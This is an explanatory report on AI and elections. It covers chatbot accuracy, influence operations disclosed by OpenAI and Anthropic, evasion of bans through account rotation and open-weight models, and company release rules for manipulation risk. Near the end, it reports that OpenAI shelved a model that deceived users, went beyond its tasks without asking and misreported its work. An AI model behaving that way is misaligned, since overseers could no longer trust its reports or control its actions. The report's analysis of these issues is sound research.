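Google appears to have restricted the format of its election answers. States United noticed that election questions returned only links on days when other topics still got written summaries. Links reduce the risk that Google itself states a false deadline, but they leave voters to work out which source to trust. Before the change, 56% of Google's written summaries mentioned an official state website. Afterwards, its responses contained more links, but none recommended an official state website in words.

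### What voters can gain

A chatbot that explains voting rules accurately can help people who would not read a long official guide. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures. People who used it were 18% more accurate than a control group on questions that required detailed knowledge of a measure.

AI can also help voters resist false rumours. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election. GPT-4o prepared warnings that explained why certain rumours were false. Some participants read the warnings as articles, others discussed them with a chatbot, and a comparison group received material on other election topics. Everyone then read real articles promoting the rumours, such as the claim that large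 numbers of non-citizens were voting.

On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumours rose by 0.19 points in the comparison group and fell by 0.13 points among people who had received a warning, a difference of 0.32 points. After the election, 0.20 points of that difference remained. The warnings also reduced belief by about half a point in rumours they had not mentioned, so participants may have learned something about election rumours in general.

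The effect on trust was weaker. Confidence in the national count rose by 0.16 points at first, but after the election the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. By then, Donald Trump's victory had changed Republicans' confidence far more than the warnings had. Correcting particular falsehoods may therefore do little to raise confidence among people whose trust depends mainly on whether their side won.

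The articles reduced belief in rumours about as much as the chatbot did. Only 624 people were assigned to the articles, though, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. An election office could draft such articles with AI and check every sentence before publishing them, which would avoid most of the risk of a live chatbot adding a new mistake.

### Small error rates and large numbers of voters

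The United States has about 270 million adults. If 8% of them asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, as a Pew survey found, that is about 22 million people. Suppose that each asked two questions about how to vote. Bode and Groome report that most answers in an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. At the better end of that range:

22 million people × 2 questions × 0.05 = 2.2 million wrong answers

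At 92% accuracy, there would be about 3.5 million mistakes. Most of them would not cause anyone to lose their vote, and the number of questions is a guess. Bode and Groome cite research in which political questions made up 5% to 18% of queries in collections from Grok and ChatGPT, far more than the roughly 0.5% reported for Claude.

Whether chatbots make voters worse informed depends on what those voters would have done without them, so even an accurate count of wrong answers would not be enough to tell. Some would have searched the web, asked a relative or visited an official website, and others would not have looked for an answer. If those alternatives gave wrong answers 8% of the time, a chatbot with a 5% error rate would prevent about 1.3 million mistakes. If everyone would otherwise have used an official website that was wrong 1% of the time, the same chatbot would add about 1.8 million.

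Velez made the same point to the New York Times, saying that few voters would spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but he thought the tools were becoming more accurate. What voters would do without a chatbot also varies. A man in Baltimore told the Times that he had spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote, but only one hour when he used Claude. A Californian had felt overwhelmed by a list of 61 candidates for governor before he turned to Claude. Claude may have replaced careful research for the Baltimore man, while the Californian might otherwise have guessed.

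None of the 2026 audits measured what voters would have learned elsewhere. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot, a search engine or an official website, ask them all the same questions about how to vote, and compare how many each group gets right.

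## Checking the assessment against real elections and detected misuse

After a release, an assessor can compare the forecast with what people did with the model. Suppose the forecast gave a 20% chance that someone would use it within a year to mislead a large number of voters. The year passes and nobody finds such an operation. If investigators would have noticed half of all such operations, the chance that one took place unseen is about 11%:

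(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If they would have noticed only one in ten, the chance is still about 18%. Finding no misuse in an election is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people were looking where it would have appeared.

### The 2024 elections

The United States and dozens of other countries held national elections in 2024, and the main reviews found that AI had much less effect on them than people had feared. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many people had expected the American presidential election to be the "first AI election", full of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI).

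The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published several of these reviews. In May 2024 it reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024. None of the 19 results clearly departed from what the polls had suggested. The institute later counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the American election, it found no evidence that such material had measurably changed the result, but cautioned that there was too little data on how voters had reacted to it.

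Comparing results with polls can reveal only large effects. Polls often miss a candidate's share by two or three points, so this comparison would not detect a deepfake that lowered a candidate's share by one point. The sample of 19 elections is also small. Even if polls could expose every changed result, and AI changed the winner in 15% of such elections, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changed winners in 19 elections (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

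For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan instead examined individual cases, using 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from government retribution. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to get a similar result would often have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that political misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the tools that produce it.

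This argument about marginal risk works well for a single famous fake but less well for large numbers of them. If a fake costs $300 to make by hand, making a separate one for each of 1,000 towns costs $300,000, which a state can afford but a lone activist usually can't.

Critics also point out that these reviews could count only what somebody had noticed. WIRED's list could not include a cloned voice that circulated in a closed WhatsApp group and never reached a journalist. AI-written text is even harder to count because it usually carries no sign of its origin. A campaign that used a model to write 10,000 comments would probably not appear in a list of deepfakes. The reviews are good evidence that public fakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but they provide little evidence about private messages or AI-written text.

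### Romania's annulled presidential vote

People who dispute the reassuring reviews most often cite Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent who had been below 10% in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

Two days earlier, the president had declassified intelligence files about the campaign. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who paid about $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The files pointed to a state actor and described similarities with Russian operations elsewhere, but they did not trace the campaign to a particular office or include the underlying evidence. The Romanian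 news site Snoop then reported that tax investigators had linked one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu to money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race.

The authorities described coordinated accounts and undeclared payments, neither of which requires a chatbot. The court mentioned the opaque use of "artificial intelligence" in the campaign in its ruling, but did not identify any AI-generated material that had misled voters or estimate how many votes such material had changed. The phrase may refer to TikTok's recommendation system, which decides what each user sees next. That system is also AI, but it is a different technology from a frontier model, so testing a chatbot before release would reveal nothing about it.

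The strength of the evidence was disputed. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election based solely on classified intelligence and should state precisely which violations it had found. Romania voted again in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from running, and Nicușor Dan won.

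Romania is strong evidence about severity, since the court annulled an election and many citizens lost confidence in either the vote or the court. It also suggests that coordinated promotion can matter in a crowded field, where 23% of the vote was enough to finish first. But it should hardly change an assessor's estimate of what a language model adds, unless someone shows that a model did work the paid influencers and old accounts could not have done.

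### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Much of the AI content in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 was openly political and came from the campaigns. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Its figure for the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000. The project called the new total "almost certainly" low because it is hard to tell when an advertisement used AI.

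One of the advertisements showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the vast majority came from Republican campaigns, which placed their Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rules govern the use of AI in political advertising. Much of the material carried no label.

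The $137 million comes to about $620,000 per advertisement. It shows how heavily campaigns relied on the technology, but forecasts should not treat it as a measure of harm. Without AI, a campaign would probably have spent most of the same money on a different attack advertisement. The effect of AI is therefore the difference between the effects of the two advertisements, which could be much smaller than either effect. Since the average effect of advertising in general elections is close to zero, this difference may be too small to detect.

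An invented scene can deceive people without changing any votes. Someone who believes that El-Sayed laughed at those cards has a false belief about a candidate. To measure that harm, researchers would have to ask viewers what they thought had really happened.

### Chatbots that speak for a campaign

Some campaigns also used generative AI to hold conversations with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that as the practice grows, voters may receive false information, or promises that the campaign does not endorse. For example, a chatbot asked about pensions may make a generous promise that the candidate has never made. Such errors are harder to catch than those in a leaflet, which staff can check once before printing, because a chatbot writes new replies for every voter and nobody at the campaign may read most of them.

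These conversations are also much harder to study than advertisements. Researchers can record what appears on television, but normally only the voter, the campaign and its suppliers have a record of a chat. Nobody appears to count campaign chatbots the way Wesleyan counts advertisements. To replace the assumed 2% of voters in a vote estimate with a real figure, an assessor would need campaigns to publish how many people started a conversation and how long they stayed.

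Campaigns have begun trying to influence what ordinary chatbots say. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform called CampSight that tracks what language models tell people about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. Xinhua also cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The share planning to use AI is well above the 8% of adults in Pew's survey who had used a chatbot for information about the election. People don't always do what they plan, and the two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure is safer for estimating exposure.

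### Analyses published after the vote

The first analyses of the midterms were reassuring. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) appeared nine days after the vote. Later in November, Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the election's most deepfaked candidates, had won his Senate race in Texas. Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI advertisements, suffered heavy losses.

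None of the analyses published by early December appears to have measured the effect of AI on an election result. Talarico won, so the deepfakes did not defeat him, but they may have lost him votes, or gained him some by annoying people. The Republican losses are no better as evidence, because the party could have done worse without the advertisements. A simple comparison of races with and without AI advertisements would mix up the effect of the advertisements with the reasons for buying them, because campaigns spend most in close races and a candidate who is behind may be more willing to try something new.

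A campaign could measure the effect of using AI by showing the AI version of an advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary version in others, then comparing how the areas voted. No campaign seems to have published such a test. Bode and Groome list the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions in their account of a meeting of researchers held days before the vote.

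Experts told CNA that the real harm may be deeper divisions and a loss of trust. This is plausible, but it needs the same scrutiny as the claim that AI swings elections. Americans were divided and distrustful before AI could generate videos. To show that AI made this worse, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly and record what each had seen.

The midterms may also be a poor guide to later elections. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had yet to try many of the possibilities. Weak early results are some evidence that the technology is less powerful than people feared, but they don't show what more experienced users could do with it.

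Foreign interference may have been harder to detect in 2026 than in 2024. US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations in 2024, according to The Fulcrum. In October 2026, people interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. An election official who receives a suspicious message may recognise it as part of a campaign only if a federal agency or technology company has seen the same message elsewhere. If fewer of them share what they see, investigators will miss more operations, and finding no successful foreign operation in 2026 should lower a risk forecast less than finding none in 2024.

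### What OpenAI has caught since 2024

Developers can see some attempts that election officials never hear about, because the people behind an influence operation may use a developer's chatbot to plan it and write its material. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the accounts they find doing this and publish selected cases. Both rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within a single community on one platform) to Category Six.

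The early cases reached few people. None of the five influence operations OpenAI described in May 2024 rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. That August, OpenAI banned Iranian accounts that had produced comments on both sides of the presidential race. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* rated the operation at the low end of Category Two because most of the posts it identified had few or no likes, shares or comments.

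Later cases support Nimmo's explanation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, OpenAI compared AI-generated posts that operators had created in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. An assessor who measured only the quality of a model's propaganda would wrongly predict a similar number of views for every post in the batch.

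OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two operations that addressed the distribution problem by getting other organisations to carry their message. In one, Iranian accounts used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, improve the long articles written under their names and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the company traced nearly 100 of these articles, published by roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

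OpenAI counted the articles published under the names of invented journalists, not the false claims in them. Such articles can contain true statements, so the count doesn't establish that they were fabricated news stories, as Ahmed calls them. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran, with less on American politics, so the operation is weak evidence about attempts to change votes. The outlets also differed in how much they checked. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 of the articles, whereas the posts on Daily Kos appeared in a section where anyone can write without review.

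Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. If he is right, Nimmo's point from 2024 needs a qualification, because better writing can sometimes help an operation get distribution. It did not help the operators' comments on social media, but it did help them get articles past editors, who judge an unknown writer largely by the quality of the article.

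The other operation was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The rating came from a chain of events that began in Peru. The operators reported posing as an education authority there and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

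The highest rating therefore went to a trick that needed little more than a convincing email. OpenAI mostly saw the Russians use ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and much less often to create campaign material. The reports are useful to investigators because they describe activity outside ChatGPT, but they are unreliable because the operators claimed credit for some events they had not caused. An assessor could overestimate the operation by taking the reports at face value, or overestimate ChatGPT's role by crediting it with the operation's full reach.

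OpenAI described the signs that linked the two groups to Russia and Iran, such as the language of their prompts and their use of VPNs, which hide a user's location. It does not appear to have explained what first led it to either group. Linvill thought the Russians' habit of using AI to save effort had helped get them caught.

### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes nine influence operations, six of which are in the table.

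| Operation | Scale | Reach | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, linked to a technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fake news site and voter data for all 222 constituencies | Category Two | Its own detection systems |
| A French advertising agency working for unknown clients | About 70 fake news sites and at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages | Category Two | An investigation already under way |
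| One person in Bangladesh supporting the Awami League, a party out of power | 29 Claude accounts, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three | An internal investigation |
| One person in Kenya praising the government and attacking the opposition | Posts in batches of 50 | Category One | A tip from OpenAI |
| A Russian-run media operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news sites | Category Four | A tip from a group that tracks Russian operations |
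| Writers for Russian state media, including outlets aimed at Moldova | Four accounts | No rating | Its own detection systems |

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. State media reached the largest real audiences, through radio stations and television channels they already had. Two companies with different users have reached the same conclusion about distribution, which makes it more credible than if it rested on either company's cases alone.

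The ratings reflect where material spread more than how many people it persuaded. The Bangladeshi videos received a Category Three rating because they appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. View counts can also be a poor measure of reach. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views to send each target, and someone requested a million on the prime minister's account, which an outsider might have mistaken for views by a million people.

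In the Moldovan case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news and polling data into Russian-language articles. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Several outlets repeated the stories, which made them seem independently confirmed. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,090 views. Sandu's party won a majority. Like Talarico's win, this shows only that the campaign did not defeat her side.

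The timing of the bans is less reassuring. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the Moldovan ban came at least two months after the country voted, but the company removed the account in Kenya well before the 2027 election. The relevant figure for a forecast is the number of operations a company stops before polling day, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes.

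### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees only what people do with its own models, so unless companies share information, each may see only part of an operation. The Kenyan case came to light because OpenAI noticed a banned operator returning to its service and warned Anthropic. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image descriptions to another company's model, since Claude could not generate pictures.

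Bans also have a limited effect on determined users. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expected the operator to open new ones. OpenAI first reported a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024 and was still tracking it a year later, when it was making videos with an AI newsreader. Bans do slow operators down, but someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy and run, has no account to lose, and the developer never sees the prompts. If strict monitoring pushes the most careful operators towards such models, companies may report fewer cases while the number of operations stays the same.

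The published cases of misuse are not a random sample. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. An assessor can use them to show that something has happened, such as the sale of election manipulation as a service, but not to calculate how often it happens.

If OpenAI and Anthropic compared complete lists of the operations they had found, they could roughly estimate how many both had missed. Suppose that OpenAI had found 20 operations and Anthropic 10, with four on both lists. Anthropic's list would contain a fifth of OpenAI's cases (4 ÷ 20). If it also contained a fifth of all operations, there would be about 50 in total, and 24 of them would be on neither list. Biologists use this method to count fish. The method assumes that the companies find cases independently, but they exchange tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The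 estimate would also leave out operations that run entirely on downloaded models, because these could not appear on either list.

The record also contains little evidence about the newest models, because none of the influence operations in Anthropic's report used its Fable or Mythos models. Those models' safeguards may have kept the operators away, or the operators may have found cheaper models good enough or not yet switched. If cheaper models were good enough, the operators' results depended mostly on other factors, and a more capable model might not have helped them much.

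### From reach to votes

Even a complete list of operations would not show how many people changed their minds. OpenAI counted about 255,000 views across 50 Stop News videos on YouTube, about 5,100 each, and found no sign that anyone had re-shared them or that the press had cited them (OpenAI, 2025). A view may last a few seconds, and one person may account for many views. Some viewers will already have agreed with the video, and others will have watched it to mock it.

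Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe an operation directly once the material is live, and then depends on public posts, information from other platforms and reporting by journalists. To measure persuasion, researchers need to know who saw the material and compare them with similar people who did not. Researchers could do this for Russia's fake Twitter accounts in 2016 because they had a list of the accounts and could survey users whose exposure they knew. They detected no effect from the accounts.

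Nobody has done the same for an AI operation in a recent election, and a study of private conversations would be harder still. A chatbot's developer knows which users discussed the election but usually doesn't know how they voted. Pollsters can ask people how they voted but can't see their chats. The two could jointly invite users to share their election conversations and answer surveys before and after the vote. People who agreed would differ from those who refused, so the researchers would still need some random variation in what the chatbot did, as in the eight-week experiment on basic income.

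## Reaching a release decision, and why the risk is often judged unlikely

After testing, someone at the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google and OpenAI have published rules for this decision. Their rules for manipulation are looser than those for weapons or cyberattacks, so the decision depends heavily on the reasons assessors give for calling a distorted election unlikely.

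### How Google accepts a risk

Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable by definition, reasoning that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The rule does not require reviewers to consider how many people will use the model or how many elections are coming up.

If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google can release it only after reviewers judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. They consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, what rival models can do and how well protected those are, and how often people have tried similar misuse before. Google must also produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, which reviewers can check. It gives no figure for "acceptable" and concedes that its assessments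 often involve some subjective analysis.

Google applied this rule when it launched Gemini 3 Pro. The model had passed the alert level for cyberattacks, so Google tested it on 13 harder and more realistic challenges. It completed none of them from start to finish, and experts concluded that it was below the threshold. Because the model was below every threshold, including the one for manipulation, Google deemed it acceptable and approved the launch through its internal process. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it applies safeguards as if the model had.

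Outsiders cannot tell who makes these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 analysis by a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, is positive about much of the framework. But it notes that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### How OpenAI accepts a risk

OpenAI is clearer about who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. According to OpenAI, company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can also decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision.

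This makes a specific person responsible, but that person also runs the business and helps choose who gives the safety advice. The board is the only check in the process that does not depend on the company's managers.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the group assesses only the tracked dangers, which no longer include persuasion. OpenAI still has to consider manipulation in the release decision because its 2026 governance document commits it to writing down why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. That document has no risk tiers for manipulation, so the company has to justify accepting the risk without saying what level would be too high.

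Neither company has published a full argument that a distorted election is unlikely. Five reasons for thinking it is come up repeatedly in their documents and in the wider debate, and some are stronger than others.

### The model is below the threshold

A threshold is most useful when the company sets it before seeing the results, because a team eager to launch then can't explain away a bad score. Staying below the threshold in a well-designed test is real evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

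However, companies choose their thresholds and can change them. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier Google model, reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better than that model on one set of biology questions but did not reach the alert level, because Google had revised its method. Google says the new method reflects real-world harm more accurately, and it may be right. But comparing only the two verdicts would wrongly suggest that the newer model knew less about biology.

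The manipulation threshold is also high, since it requires severe harm. A result below it therefore supports only the claim that the model probably cannot cause severe harm through manipulation in conversation. It does not rule out someone using the model to distort an election.

### Few voters will be exposed

This reason has the best evidence. In the race between A and B with one million voters, B must win 5,000 votes from A to tie. With the 2.1-point effect from the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, that would take conversations with about 238,000 people (5,000 ÷ 0.021), nearly a quarter of all voters, even if the effect did not fade. Fewer than one in 100 people who saw the Meta advertisement for a chatbot talked to it.

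However, exposure can rise after release even if the model stays the same. The company might build the model into a search engine or a phone, or let it start conversations on its own. An assessment based on last year's usage figures would then be out of date. Changing the result of a close race also takes far less exposure. If A led by only 1,000 votes, about 24,000 conversations would be enough.

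An assessor can deal with this by making the judgement conditional on exposure. For example, the company could state that the risk is acceptable as long as fewer than 5% of voters discuss the election with its chatbot, and then check whether the share stays below that limit. Developers can already estimate how many of their users' conversations concern elections, so this would not require a new kind of measurement.

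Even if voters rarely use chatbots, someone could still use a model to run fake accounts or attack an election office.

### Rival models can already do the same

If people can already download an equally persuasive model, withholding another one may protect few voters and deprive many people of a useful product. Both Google and OpenAI can take this into account. Under Google's rules, reviewers consider rival models only after the company has decided whether a model has reached the threshold, when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

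The argument's weakness becomes clear if every developer uses it. In this example, three companies are about to finish equally capable models. The figures in this table are invented.

| Models available | Chance of a seriously distorted election within a year | Increase from the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – |
| One | 4% | 3 points |
| Two | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Three | 4.8% | 0.3 points |

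The last two companies can truthfully say that their models add little risk. The company that finishes first can say that its rivals will release theirs within weeks, so waiting would only delay the increase. All three release their models, and the risk rises almost fivefold, though no company has to justify more than a small part of the increase.

The same reasoning can weaken safeguards. If every company may relax its protections to match the least careful rival, that rival sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI tries to prevent this in its Preparedness Framework. It will relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release only after rigorously confirming that the rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must also:

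- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

These are sensible conditions, but they apply only to the tracked dangers. OpenAI appears to have published no equivalent for manipulation.

The calculation of marginal risk also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, although one company's choice can influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that companies can also push one another towards better safety. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became much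 more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size, but it is still a reason not to assume that holding back a model achieves nothing.

Two models with the same score can also add very different amounts of risk. A downloadable model may argue as well as a popular chatbot, but it does not have hundreds of millions of users who already trust it. A fair comparison would include reach, price, languages and safeguards as well as persuasiveness.

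The argument is therefore useful for estimating what withholding one model would achieve, but not for deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable. An assessor should report both the risk that the release adds and the total risk once the model and its rivals are available. Governments need the total because only they can set rules for every company.

### The harm is slow, so society can respond

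Google treats the slowness of manipulation only as a reason for lighter security, but an assessor could easily go further and call slow harm unlikely. The assessor might reason that opponents can answer a false claim, journalists can investigate it, and most of a conversation's effect fades within months.

This is reasonable for much of a campaign, but less so just before election day. If a false claim persuades a voter in the final week, their vote still counts towards a lasting result, even if they change their mind before the winner takes office.

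There is also little time to correct a result after the vote. In the United States, presidential electors vote about six weeks after election day. Detection can take much longer. The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 had been placing articles for about 15 months. Even if investigators find an operation in time, they have to show that it affected the result. If they proved that it reached 50,000 voters in a race decided by 3,000 votes, a court would still want to know how many of those voters changed their choice because of it. That is hard to establish because ballots are secret.

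The best reply is that democracies have remedies even after the vote, as Romania showed when it annulled its 2024 presidential election. But an annulment is itself very disruptive, and the next election may be four or five years away. By then the government may have made irreversible decisions.

The argument that harm would develop slowly is much stronger a year before an election than a week before it. A developer that relies on this argument could, for example, review suspicious accounts faster in the last weeks of a major campaign and wait until officials have certified the result before loosening any election safeguards.

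### The company can catch misuse later

OpenAI's view is that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing before release, and there is a good case for this. Testers examine the model's answers to individual requests, which may all look harmless, while investigators who monitor real use can look for many accounts working together.

For the dangers it tracks, OpenAI accepts monitoring as a safeguard only if it can stop misuse before it reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm". The company suggests measuring how much misuse the monitors find, how quickly staff respond, and how many accounts testers can create before anyone notices. It does not appear to have published such figures for influence operations, so outsiders can't tell whether its monitoring of manipulation would meet the standard it sets for other dangers.

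The faster a company stops a persuasion operation, the fewer votes the operation gains. Suppose an operation holds 2,000 persuasive conversations a day, each with a different voter and with the 2.1-point effect from the American experiment. It would gain about 420 votes if the company stopped it after 10 days, and about 2,520 if the company took 60 days. These figures are illustrative, but they show why companies that monitor for misuse still need persuasion tests. Without a measured effect, nobody could say how quickly the monitors need to work.

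A search for malicious users also misses some routes to harm entirely, including downloaded models, wrong answers to honest voters, and any slant the company itself adds.

A company can both test for manipulation before release and monitor its models afterwards, as Google does. If OpenAI thinks these tests are too immature to base a release decision on, it could still run them and publish the results without setting a pass mark. That would give its investigators early warning when a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

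### What "unlikely" means in numbers

People use the word "unlikely" for very different probabilities. The United Nations' climate panel uses it for 0% to 33%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 20% to 45%. Two readers could agree with the same assessment even if one takes "unlikely" to mean one in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean one in four.

The period matters just as much. Suppose that each national election has a 1% chance of serious distortion with a model's help, and that the elections are independent. All the figures here are illustrative. If the judgement covers only the next five elections, the chance of at least one serious distortion is about 5%. If the model stays in use through 60 elections, it is much higher:

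1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

An assessor could therefore be right that distortion is unlikely in any particular election, even though there is a 45% chance that it happens in at least one. If the chance in each election were 0.1% rather than 1%, the total would be about 6%. That difference matters a great deal, but an assessor could describe both 1% and 0.1% as "unlikely".

Independence is a strong assumption when the same model is in use everywhere. In the most extreme alternative, there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that distorts the elections in all 60 countries, and otherwise it distorts none. Each election still has a 1% chance of distortion and the expected number of distorted elections is still 0.6, but the chance of at least one is now only 1%. The truth is probably in between, because a shared flaw can affect many elections, but local media, voting rules and the closeness of the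 race vary.

Any such number would be rough, and a precise figure could suggest more knowledge than the assessor has. A range such as "between 0.2% and 4% over the next year" avoids most of this problem, because it admits a lot of uncertainty but still makes a claim that others can dispute. Numbers also make it possible to check a company's record. If the company assigns a 1% chance to each of 100 separate outcomes and ten of them happen, its estimates were almost certainly too low.

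### Recent decisions to hold models back

Companies sometimes delay or cancel a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without asking for further directions. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and did not always accurately report what it had done. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent, an improvement that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

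"Deception" here means misleading the user about the model's work. A model that does this might also mislead voters, but the reported findings do not concern persuasion or elections.

Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The pause is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Amodei gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his essay from that September, listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the main risks.

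Governments can also intervene. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI, again for security reasons, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

Nothing public suggests that concerns about manipulation influenced any of these decisions. This is weak evidence that the models posed little risk to elections, because a company can hold back a model only for problems it looks for. OpenAI had stopped assessing persuasion before release more than a year earlier, so a worrying persuasion score could hardly have been among its reasons for shelving Astra. The decisions do show that companies will accept commercial losses when a test result gives them a clear reason, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what result on manipulation would be a clear reason.

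### What a sound written judgement contains

A company should be able to explain its conclusion clearly enough for an outsider to find the weak points. This table shows how it might do so for one route to harm, using a fictional model and invented figures.

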